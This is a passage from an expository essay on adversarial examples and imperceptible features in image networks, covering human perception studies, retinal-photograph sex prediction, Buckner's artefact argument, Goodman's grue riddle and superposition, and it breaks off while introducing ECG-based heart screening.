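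When the right answer was available, people made more mistakes on perturbed pictures than on clean ones or on control pictures, which had the same perturbation added upside down. With cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants did worse on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 did worse on them than on the controls.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured the size of the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Their first experiment has the same design and numbers of participants as the earlier study, so it probably uses the same data. The perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval) compared with the upside-down control. When 50 other people sorted cats from dogs without a time limit, they misclassified 13.5% of perturbed pictures and 8.9% of controls. Veerabadran and colleagues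 concede that such large perturbations may simply cover up parts of the picture that people need.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Their next three experiments removed the time limit and the large perturbations. Between 389 and 396 people took part in each, choosing which of two versions of the same photograph looked more like a given class. The versions differed only in the perturbation, which changed each pixel by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps.

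In the strictest of these experiments, the photograph belonged to neither of the classes targeted by the perturbations. It might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the cleaner picture would give the same answer to both questions and score 50%.

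Over all four perturbation sizes combined, people followed the perturbation on about 55% to 57% of trials. When its size was two steps, they followed it on 52%, a small but statistically reliable difference from chance. A network that was not used to make the perturbations followed them on 85.3%.

Following the perturbation 52% of the time is far from recognising it. People would reach 52% if they recognised something on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest, or if every perturbation influenced them very slightly. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual pictures were responsible, which makes the second explanation more likely. The information gets into the eye, but no single person could sort pictures with it. If each person independently had a 52% chance of following the perturbation on any picture, it would take about 1,700 people for the majority to follow it 95% of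 the time.

People made few errors when naming the object in a single picture, even with perturbations of 16 steps. Perturbations of this size therefore hardly change the labels annotators write, so they barely weaken the argument that annotators determine the label by what they see.

The two-step perturbation counts as perceptible if any reliable influence on people's choices is enough, but not if people have to reach 75%. Perceptibility also depends on the network used to generate the perturbation. In a further experiment with 16-step perturbations, people found those from a self-attention network, a newer design that directly compares distant parts of a picture, more convincing than those from a convolutional network. The self-attention network's perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of the edges.

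### Guessing the network's label

Other test pictures are plainly visible but seem meaningless. A computer can evolve patterns of lines, blobs or coloured static until a network labels one of them "bagel" or "robin" with high confidence. People can see the pattern, but it is an open question whether they can also see a bagel or robin in it.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told people that a machine had labelled such pictures and asked them to guess the label. Most of the eight experiments had about 200 participants. In the first, people saw 48 patterns one at a time and chose between the network's label and another pattern's label, picked at random. They chose the network's label 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants beat chance, and those figures were high throughout, even when people were simply asked what the picture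 showed.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that this way of counting makes weak agreement look strong. The third column of the table shows their calculation of how often the average participant agreed with the network.

| Pictures and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
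| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels at once | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

With 48 patterns and 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone counted participants as agreeing with the network if they chose its label for at least two patterns, and also counted half of those who did so for exactly one. By that method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. In the two versions with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the network on half or more of the patterns.

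The averages are still above chance, which Dujmović and colleagues attribute to educated guessing. For example, the network labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", a sensible guess for something orange and glowing when the other options are random. When 100 people were given closer alternatives for ten patterns, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" for this one, they agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives. The network assigned its own label more than 99% confidence, out of 1,000 possible labels.

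The researchers chose the close alternatives using their own judgement, so the 28.5% depends partly on how well they chose. For patterns that at least nine of ten networks had labelled alike, agreement fell below chance, so people found the researchers' alternatives more convincing than the networks' label. In a different experiment that did not depend on this choice, Dujmović and colleagues made new pictures of coloured static, showed people three at a time, and asked which one matched a given class. People did no better than chance, either overall or on any single picture.

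Both sides are partly right, because the answer varies by picture. One of the original patterns, labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chainlink fence, and people agreed with the network's label. But on 21 of the 48 patterns, people's agreement with the network was at or below chance.

Dujmović and colleagues add that eyesight can't be the main reason for the disagreement, since people see many of these features and ignore them. This is a problem for the narrow version of the perceptual definition, which counts only features people cannot see. It excludes a pattern of orange curves because people can see the curves, even though no one would call the resulting image a volcano.

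### Recent tests of what people notice

Researchers often call a change imperceptible without testing it on anyone. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that recolour a photograph or rebuild it with an image generator. Such attacks have no limit on how much a pixel may change, but the result is supposed to look untouched. In tests with 346 participants, none of the six achieved this. GPT-4o, a multimodal model, consistently flagged pictures altered by only four of the six attacks, so it could serve as a first check but not replace human participants.

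Fazlija and colleagues also give a testable definition of an imperceptible change. People rate how modified each picture looks, and a change is imperceptible if the average ratings of the altered and original pictures differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, which the researchers set at 0.2. A change can meet this definition even if some people see it clearly. If one rater in ten scored the altered pictures two points higher and the others saw no difference, the average would rise by 0.2, which is within the tolerance. The researchers excluded colour-blind participants, whose ratings would have made the attacks seem less noticeable than they are to most people.

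Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual attack by changing a picture as much as possible while keeping the network's label correct. Some CIFAR-10 pictures dissolved into coloured noise, but the network still labelled them correctly with near certainty. A second network labelled 48.5% of the altered pictures correctly, and a pilot test with five people also found a large gap. Because the attack steers the picture towards what the network associates with the label, it may add evidence for that label rather than preserve real features of, say, a cat. When Borji tested altered versions of larger photographs on another network, only about 10% kept their label. Much of what people fail to see in these pictures may therefore be specific to one network.

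Newer network designs are not consistently closer to human vision. In their 2026 study of robust networks, Reznik and colleagues also found a weak positive relation between how strongly the two convolutional networks favoured their answers and how confident participants were in theirs. In the experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues, however, the self-attention network matched people better.

### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

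In the experiments so far, researchers created the pattern themselves. The best-known natural case comes from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a network on about 1.8 million images and found that it could also predict the patient's sex, with an AUC of 0.97. Ophthalmologists, who look at such photographs every day, had not known that the images differed between men and women.

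Three years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot, Pontikos and Liu then reached an AUC of 0.93 with about a tenth as many photographs. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another source but stayed far above chance.

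Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps of the areas that mattered to their network. The maps highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the samples and the blood vessels in 71%. A heatmap doesn't show why an area mattered, so an ophthalmologist who looked at the highlighted disc would still not know which of its features indicated that the patient was male.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues set out to find how a network can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the eye, and to teach people to do the same. They trained a network on only 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.73 on held-out photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on those from a public collection. They then used the network to alter photographs until it classified them more strongly as male or female.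 The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

The researchers drew up 14 guesses from these pictures, such as "the optic disc is larger in men" and "male eyes have more vessel branches", and tested each one by measurement. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. In the male eyes, the ring around the optic disc was darker, and the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quadrant of the retina.

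The second round of testing was well worth the trouble. In the first 100 photographs, the sexes differed in the number of branches by 1.07 standard deviations, and in the next 400 by only 0.27. The largest of the five confirmed differences, in the number of branching points, was 0.30 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, someone who used this one alone to pick the male eye from a pair would be right about

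Φ(0.30/√2) ≈ 58%

of the time, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, neither reliably different from chance. In about 15 minutes of training, participants watched a short presentation about the cues and practised on 50 pairs, with the right answer shown after each choice. Afterwards the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

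That is a much larger effect than the 52% in the perturbation experiments, and each participant could now use the feature on purpose. The ophthalmologists' years of practice gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of chick sexing, a skill that professionals take years to acquire. Once researchers had identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to beginners, the beginners did as well as the professionals. People may therefore have more trouble finding such a feature than seeing it.

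It is less certain that the five cues caused the improvement. Every participant got both the explanation and the practice, so nobody knows how well they would have done with practice alone. They scored 74.3% and 80.2% during practice, considerably higher than afterwards, so some of what they learned may have faded quickly. The five cues also look too weak to explain the result. If the cues were independent, the differences in the 400 photographs would together give about 65% accuracy on such pairs. They are not independent, since a retina with more branching points also has more branches, so the true figure should be lower. Participants may have picked up something else from the practice pairs, or the test photographs may have shown larger differences.

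The cues don't explain all of the networks' accuracy. AUC is the chance of ranking a random man's eye above a random woman's, which is the same task the participants had. In 100 pairs, trained people made about 34 mistakes. The network Delavari and colleagues trained would make about 27, and the one Poplin and colleagues trained on far more photographs would make about 3. Trained people therefore achieved roughly 70% of the first network's advantage over guessing, but only about a third of the second's. These proportions are rough because the photographs came from different collections.

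Delavari and colleagues accept that their list is incomplete. Other studies suggest that the sexes also differ in the macula, the central area of the retina, but it did not stand out in the pictures the researchers used to form their guesses. Korot and colleagues found that accuracy was 85.4% in healthy eyes and 69.4% in eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula. Ipek Oruç, who led the Vancouver study, also takes the remaining errors as a sign that there are more differences to find, according to Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024). Some of the errors may instead occur because people judge the darkness of a ring less exactly than software measures it.

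### A line that moves with training

Suppose a network relies on the dark ring around the optic disc. If shortcuts are features that people cannot perceive, then for those 57 people the ring was a shortcut when the training session began and a legitimate feature 15 minutes later, even though neither the network nor the eyes in the photographs had changed.

Under the failure definition, too, an unchanged rule can stop being a shortcut when a developer restricts the program to certain hospitals, so a change of status is not absurd in itself. But that restriction prevents errors. Teaching ophthalmologists about the ring doesn't prevent any of the network's errors, though it may help them catch some.

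A defender can reply that untrained eyesight was never the standard. A shadow on an X-ray counts as visible even if a layperson would miss it, and bacteria count as visible now that there are microscopes. If the standard is what people can perceive with suitable training and instruments, the dark ring was already legitimate before the training session, which only revealed that it was.

The reply works for the ring, but the defender now has to say what counts as perceiving a feature. People can detect almost anything in a digital picture with good enough instruments. Rescaling the brightness brings out faint detail, and a computer can print any perturbation at a hundred times its strength. Elsayed and colleagues mention a well-known perturbation that makes a network classify a panda as a gibbon. When it is magnified, people see a pattern but find no meaningful structure in it. To exclude such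 patterns, the defender has to require that people can learn to tell the classes apart by the feature, not just detect it.

No experiment can show for good that people cannot perceive a feature, because if they fail to learn it, the teaching may have been at fault. Before 2023, an ophthalmologist could reasonably have said that nobody can tell a man's retina from a woman's. Teaching methods are also improving. *L-WISE (2024)* proposes using adversarially trained networks to choose and enhance the pictures that teach beginners to recognise moths, skin lesions and tissue samples, and other researchers have tried to teach chess experts a chess program's concepts. Anyone who calls a feature imperceptible must also say how well people would have to do for it to count as perceptible. The retinal cues qualify if 66% is enough, but if people have to match the best network, most of what that network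 uses does not.

The defender could instead define perceptible features as those that the ophthalmologists at a particular clinic can use today, given their training and equipment. Researchers could measure that, and the result would be useful to anyone who has to check the network's answers. But two clinics could then reach opposite verdicts on the same network. The argument about who decides the label also gives ophthalmologists no special authority here, because the label is the patient's sex, which comes from a record.

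A cue does not become more reliable when people learn to see it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes an attempt to tell boys from girls among 109 schoolchildren using measurements of the retina, including the colour around the optic disc and the angles of the arteries. The AUC was 0.56 when the children were eight and a half and 0.73 three years later. An ophthalmologist who had learned such cues from adult eyes might well do no better than guessing with young children, and so might a network that relied on them.

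## Signal, noise or artefact of the model

People can learn to see a pattern without finding out what produces it, and they cannot tell from a network's accuracy either. In the debate over the 2019 experiments, most researchers took the patterns that people cannot see to be either noise, meaning accidents of the training pictures that the network has memorised, or signal, meaning real properties of the things in the pictures. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, adds a third possibility, that a pattern is an artefact, which arises when an instrument or a method of processing interacts with the world. The patterns are not noise, since they also predict labels in new pictures, but Buckner argues that this does not show they are signal, because they could be artefacts.

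### Patterns that an instrument makes

Lens flares are Buckner's simplest example. When strong light scatters inside a camera, rings or streaks appear in the photograph. They predict the light source's position and brightness, and a program trained to find the sun could use them successfully on new photographs from the same camera. But the flare is not in the sky, and its appearance depends on the lens and its filters as much as on the sun.

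Artefacts also occur in human vision. During a stay in Germany, sunlight flickering through a forest on a favourite cycling route reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had no auras anywhere else during the stay, so the aura perfectly predicted cycling through that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a property of the forest.

The third example comes from signal processing. Suppose an engineer describes a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and +1 by adding up *N* smooth waves:

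(4/π) · [sin *x* + sin(3*x*)/3 + … + sin((2*N* − 1)*x*)/(2*N* − 1)].

With five waves, the sum overshoots just after each upward jump and peaks at about 1.18, although the true value is 1. With 125 waves, the peak is still about 1.18 but is closer to the jump, 0.2% of a full cycle away instead of 5%. Mathematicians call this the Gibbs phenomenon. The overshoot is useful for locating the signal's jumps but unreliable for measuring its height. In the version of the argument published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Buckner imagines both uses with heartbeat recordings. The overshoot might help to separate the phases of the beat, but someone who read the heart's voltage from it to calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake.

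An artefact can predict because it depends on something real, such as the sun or the jump, so accuracy on new data cannot distinguish it from signal. The danger is that people will infer something false from it, for instance that the sky contains a ring. A program that only has to report whether the sun is in the picture can safely use the lens flare as long as the lens stays the same.

Once people understand an artefact's origin, they can exploit it or remove it. The Doppler shift makes a train's horn seem to change pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself does not change. Weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate how fast something is approaching. Early image-generating networks left faint checkerboards in their pictures. Researchers traced these to the step size of an operation that enlarges the image, and removed most of them by changing the operation.

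Buckner admits that "artefact" is hard to define. Engineers often use the word for unwanted effects of processing, so whether something counts as an artefact depends on the purpose. The director of the first rebooted *Star Trek* film wanted its lens flares, so they were not artefacts by this definition, but the same flares in a surveillance photograph would be. Asking where invisible features come from requires a broader definition, under which an artefact is anything that processing has helped to produce, wanted or not.

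This definition has its own difficulty, because all perception involves processing. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor but many birds have four, so birds may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. Although these contrasts depend on the bird's eye, Buckner calls the additional colours real patterns in the plumage. A spectrometer would confirm that the feathers reflect light differently, whereas no instrument will find a ring around the sun that matches the flare. The test for an invisible feature is whether the photographed things differ in some corresponding way.

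### Green, grue and the choice of features

Philosophers asked which patterns people may extend to new cases long before neural networks existed. David Hume argued that nothing can guarantee that past regularities will continue. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought it a mistake to demand such a guarantee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, Goodman compared induction with deduction, where people check logical rules against the inferences they accept and revise whichever they trust less until the two agree. The task for induction would then be to find the rules behind the predictions people accept.

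Goodman's "new riddle" shows why those rules are hard to state. Call a stone *grue* if someone first examines it before 2040 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2040 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colours for an emerald first examined in 2041. A same-distribution test can't separate them. If a jeweller sets aside a thousand emeralds examined before 2040 as a test set, both claims score 100%.

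Goodman considered the objection that the definition of grue mentions a date and the definition of green does not. He replied that this depends on which words a speaker starts with. He defined a second word, *bleen*, for stones that are blue if first examined before 2040 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen could define green as "grue if first examined before 2040, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker the definition of green mentions a date. Goodman concluded that we prefer green because it is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many earlier predictions. This explanation leaves open whether the preference is more than a historical accident.

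W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, answered that some features strike us as natural because natural selection shaped our senses to respond to them, since tracking them helped our ancestors survive. For example, an ancestor who could tell ripe fruit from green fruit ate better than one who could not.

This answer has a gap. An ancestor who sorted fruit by grue would have made the same choices as one who sorted by green, since 2040 had not arrived, so selection could not have favoured either. Training a network has the same limitation, because two rules that agree on every training example have the same training error. At best, evolution gives us some reason to trust familiar features under conditions like those in which they have already worked.

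Quine's answer does not count against unfamiliar features either. He expected sciences to abandon the inborn sense of what resembles what as they mature, moving "away from the immediate, subjective, animal sense of similarity" towards standards that come from theory (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987) suggested that AI researchers should try to evade his problem rather than solve it. Evading it has become harder, because training gives a network a measure of similarity whether or not its designers meant to choose one.

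Buckner points out that non-robust features are unnatural in Quine's sense, since an attacker can change them without changing what people say they see, but they are still predictive. Buckner's example of a science that might depend on such features is protein folding, the prediction of a protein's shape from its chain of amino acids. When the AI system AlphaFold first entered the field's main competition, it beat the best conventional models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later work suggested that networks succeed by detecting "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole chain, which Buckner speculates resemble non-robust features in images. Our ancestors never had to judge how a protein folds, so we have little reason to expect that evolution gave us the right features for it.

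For any robust feature, Nakkiran constructs a non-robust twin that is very close to grue, because the twin and the original differ only on perturbed pictures and no test on real pictures can separate them. Buckner proposes three further kinds of evidence for judging whether an invisible feature is more like green or more like grue: its origin, agreement between methods, and the effects of intervening on it.

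### Where the features come from

Buckner's first proposal is to classify non-robust features and find out which designs and training methods produce each kind. A feature that appears only with one design choice, as the checkerboards did, would be suspected of being an artefact. Buckner treats non-robust features and features that people cannot make sense of as the same group, although they only overlap. The origin of robust but imperceptible features, such as the white-pixel count, needs checking too.

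Goh began the classification with linear features, for which one can calculate the effect of an attack exactly. If the attack can move a picture by a straight-line distance of at most *ε*, the usefulness that remains is

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] − *ε*‖*a*‖/*s*,

where ‖*a*‖ is the length of the feature's weight vector and *s* is the standard deviation of the weighted sum before scaling. Goh split the truck and frog pictures in CIFAR-10 into their main components and plotted the two terms for each. The finer components were both less useful and less robust, and no single component was useful but fragile. Goh could only make such features by combining components, and found two ways of doing it.

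An *ensemble* adds up many weak, fragile patterns. In one example, the sum of 400 numbers predicted a class 97.7% of the time. Buckner describes ensembles as robust, but Goh presents them as examples of useful features that are not robust.

A *containment* mixes a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Suppose the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.8, which an attack can lower by 0.1, and the fragile one has a usefulness of 0, which an attack can lower by 3. If the two are uncorrelated and depend on different pixels, their sum, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57, which an attack can lower by √(0.1² + 3²)/√2 ≈ 2.12. The mixture therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, though all of its usefulness comes from the robust part. The robust part alone would be more useful both with an attack (0.7) and without one (0.8).

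Buckner would discard containments as artefacts, which loses nothing, and might keep ensembles. The case for keeping ensembles is weaker than it looks, because the way a network combines patterns doesn't show what put each pattern into the picture. An ensemble can be a sum of many faint traces of a cat's fur or of file compression.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, asked whether non-robust features are related to robust ones. They suggest that some non-robust features respond to small parts of a meaningful pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which look meaningless on their own. Others may respond to patterns unrelated to the dog, which they call artefacts of the dataset. These come from how someone collected the pictures, whereas Buckner's artefacts come from an instrument or a model.

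To find out, they trained networks on random-target and permuted-target sets, so that the networks would learn mainly non-robust features. They then tested these networks on pictures rebuilt from the internal representation of an adversarially trained network. In these pictures, only robust features should predict the label. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

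| Training set | CIFAR-10 (guessing: 10%) | Nine ImageNet animals (guessing: 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random target | 21% to 23% | 24% to 31% |
| Permuted target | 11% to 14% | 22% to 24% |

The ranges cover four levels of adversarial training in the network used to rebuild the pictures. The permuted-target scores, again the most important, are barely above chance on CIFAR-10, so the evidence for entanglement comes mostly from the ImageNet animals.

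The experiment also assumes that the rebuilt pictures contain no independent non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues later gave some reason to doubt this, since a network trained on similarly made pictures had learned non-robust features. Still, if some of these features respond to the texture of a dog's nose, those features reflect something real in the dog and are not artefacts of the model. People fail to recognise them because an attack changes the texture without changing the rest of the dog.

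### Interference between stored features

In Gorton and Lewis's superposition account, the problem comes from the model. A layer of a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity, and a layer with 20 neurons can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most pictures, the network can store many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature slightly activates those that overlap with it.

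Suppose a network's direction for whiskers overlaps by 0.05 with the directions for each of 100 other features. In an ordinary picture only a few of those features are active, and the network can learn to ignore the small spillover. But an attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 to the whisker feature's activation, although each change is tiny.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them and, with one exception, became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the networks represented.

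Nobody yet knows how to adjust superposition directly in a real image network. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a layer's activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of normally trained ones, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of a normally trained network from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measures are indirect and that adversarial examples may have other causes.

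If fragility comes from interference between features, it is an artefact in much the same way as the Gibbs overshoot. An engineer who describes a jump with too few waves gets an overshoot, and a network that stores many features in too few neurons gets interference, even if all the features are real.

The account explains less well why a new network trained on the permuted training set learned to recognise real cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain combinations of useful features, but they also suppose that the features an attack exploits are related to the target only by overlapping with it. A network that learned to associate wheels and leaves with cats would not recognise a real cat. The account therefore needs a further assumption, perhaps that attacks also strengthen features that cats do have, or that features which occur together in nature tend to overlap. Gorton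 and Lewis could not test this in their small networks, because each feature in the artificial data appears independently of the others.

In a follow-up, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (August 2026) used the same kind of small network to study what adversarial training removes. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and labelled them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and labelled them non-robust. At all four levels of sparsity, adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. Normally trained networks kept all 100 features at two of the levels.

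The set-up nearly guarantees the perfect match. The attack could move an input by 10% of its average length, which comes to about 1 when each feature is absent 88% of the time. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can overwhelm it. Ignoring a weak feature also adds little to the squared error, about 1/900 as much as a proportionate error on a strong feature. The data also have no labels, so "non-robust" here means weak rather than predictive and fragile. Elimadi calls the set-up an approximation.

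The 70 features were real parts of the input rather than artefacts of the model. If image networks behave the same way, adversarial training makes them less fragile partly by discarding real information.

### Do other methods find the same features?

Buckner takes the second test, triangulation, from sociology. No single survey method is fully trustworthy, so sociologists ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in answers that recur. Similarly, a feature that appears under many different learning methods is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. It is hard to know what to vary, though. Springer and colleagues compared networks with the same design and training data, and even these shared only part of what they had learned. A normally trained network recognised 58% of pictures rebuilt from the features of another normally trained network, and 80% of those rebuilt from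 the features of a network with slight adversarial training.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the learning task. They used supervised learning, which relies on labels, and three tasks that need no labels. A contrastive network learns to give similar representations to altered versions of one picture, a masked-image network fills in missing patches, and a diffusion network removes added noise. They argue that a real feature should be useful for all four tasks.

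They treat a feature *g* as a filter that turns one picture into another. For each task *T*, they train a network on filtered pictures, fit a simple linear classifier to its representations, and call the classifier's accuracy on test pictures *U*(*g*, *T*). Dividing by the accuracy *U*(*T*) that the same task achieves with unfiltered pictures makes the tasks comparable. Cross-paradigm usefulness is the worst of the four ratios:

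min over *T* of *U*(*g*, *T*) / *U*(*T*).

On CIFAR-10, this minimum ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Li and colleagues report 0.672 and 0.134. The 0.134 cannot be right, because the same row of their table lists 0.074 for contrastive learning, and the minimum cannot be higher than that. Correcting it widens the gap they describe between robust and non-robust features. With supervised learning, the non-robust features kept a ratio of 0.645.

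They conclude that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts". This is a new sense of "shortcut", because these features fail when the learning task changes, even though the data stay the same.

The ratios are weaker evidence against non-robust features than they appear, because of how Li and colleagues extracted the features. They used supervised networks to build both the robust and the non-robust pictures, much as Ilyas and colleagues had, but they allowed only a tiny change in the non-robust ones. A non-robust picture labelled "ship" might therefore be an ordinary photograph of a frog with a faint addition.

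A supervised network has to find that addition, because nothing else in the picture predicts the label. A contrastive network doesn't see the labels while it learns its representations, and it can do its task using only the frog. When Li and colleagues then fit a classifier that should answer "ship", the addition may be missing from the representation. The low score shows that these methods miss a faint pattern tailored to a supervised network, but they may still use non-robust features in ordinary photographs.

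Li and colleagues partly answer this objection in an appendix, where they extracted features from each of the other three kinds of network. They started from random noise, so there was no frog for a new network to learn from instead. The table shows the accuracy of new networks trained on these extracted features. Guessing would give 10%.

| Features extracted from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
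|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each kind of feature was most useful to the kind of network it came from, although the contrastive network did almost as well with the masked-image features as the masked-image network did. This pattern is consistent with each task having its own non-robust features, but also with the extraction always favouring whatever is peculiar to the source network, and these results cannot distinguish the two explanations.

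Attacks on networks trained on ordinary photographs are better evidence, since they need no extracted dataset. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred well between three supervised designs but poorly between learning tasks, even when the design stayed the same. Part of this failure to transfer comes from how the attack is computed rather than from the features. Attacks based on the full contrastive objective reduced a classifier's accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler objective, which pushed the picture's representation as far as possible from the original, reduced accuracy to 33.2%, though an attack aimed directly at the classification reduced it to 0.8%.

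Triangulation is also better at supporting a feature than at discrediting one. If a bird can see a real pattern in its plumage but three people with ordinary colour vision cannot, a majority vote would wrongly reject the pattern. Agreement does not rule out every artefact either. If all the photographs come from one camera, four learning methods may all find its lens flare. A researcher has to vary the camera as well as the method to expose that artefact.

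### Changing the feature in the world

Buckner's third test is to change the feature and see whether the outcome changes. Medication might prevent the migraine aura, but it would leave the forest unchanged, so the aura is not a property of the forest. Suppose scientists could alter a protein's interaction fingerprint, perhaps by adjusting the concentration of molecules that help proteins to fold, and reliably get the fold they wanted. Buckner would accept this as strong evidence that the fingerprint is more than an artefact. Even colour, which depends on the observer, can pass the test, because darkening a surface makes it absorb more of the sun's heat.

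To test whether a feature makes an animal a cat, one has to change the animal rather than its photograph. An adversarial perturbation changes the pixels and the network's answer, but not the cat. Testing a faint texture in photographs of cats would require finding what in the animal produces it, such as the fineness of its fur, and then changing that. The texture fails this test because a cat with clipped fur is still a cat. The outline of the ears also fails, because a cat that has lost an ear is still a cat. Since nobody would call a cat's ears an artefact, failing the test does not show that a feature is one.

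For the same reason, the test is too strict for diagnosis. Doctors infer diseases from their effects, and changing an effect usually doesn't change its cause. A drug that lowers a fever does not cure the infection, yet the fever was good evidence of it. Buckner concedes that the requirement may be too strong and that scientists in some fields make do with construct validity, which here means showing that a pattern holds in many situations when they cannot intervene on it.

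Reversing the test makes it too lenient, because an artefact can also pass. If a doctor cures an infection and the fever disappears, that is evidence that the infection caused the fever. But lens flare also disappears when the sun is covered. A better way to expose an artefact is to keep the subject the same and change the instrument. If someone photographs the same cat with a different lens, the flare changes but the fur does not. If the network is the suspected instrument, researchers can train a different one on the same pictures, which is triangulation again.

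In the published version, Buckner dropped the intervention test and proposed judging a feature by several kinds of explanatory merit, including precision, accuracy, fit with existing theory and stability when background conditions change. Ease of human understanding is only one of these merits, and scientists might give up some of it for gains in the others.

How much an artefact matters depends on what people want to use the feature for. A lens flare that helps a program find the sun is not a shortcut under the failure definition, as long as every user has the same lens. But a scientist who reported the flare as a discovery about the sky would be wrong even then.

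## Medical models that predict what clinicians cannot see

Medical researchers can often check a model's predictions against an independent ground truth, such as a second kind of scan, the patient's own report or an illness that appears years later. They can then use what happens to patients to judge a feature, whether or not doctors can see it.

Four checks help distinguish shortcuts from legitimate signal: whether the model still predicts well at hospitals that supplied none of its training data, whether it still predicts well after researchers control for differences in equipment and population, whether patients fare better when doctors act on its predictions, and whether something in the body could plausibly produce the pattern. The checks on sites and equipment are roughly like Buckner's triangulation, but they compare hospitals instead of learning methods. They also involve real changes,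 whereas the MedMNIST experiments used artificial noise and blur.

No single check is enough. A pattern that comes from how technicians X-ray very sick patients may hold at every hospital in a country, because the hospitals all X-ray such patients in much the same way. A pattern that reflects the disease itself may still help nobody if the disease has no treatment.

### A weak heart in an ordinary electrocardiogram

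An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity for about ten seconds through electrodes on the skin. It does not measure how well the heart pumps, so doctors use an echocardiogram for that, an ultrasound scan that takes more time and money. The scan gives the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A heart can pump weakly for years without causing symptoms. Attia, Kapa and colleagues estimate in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* that 3% to 6% of the general population have this condition, which doctors can treat once they find it.

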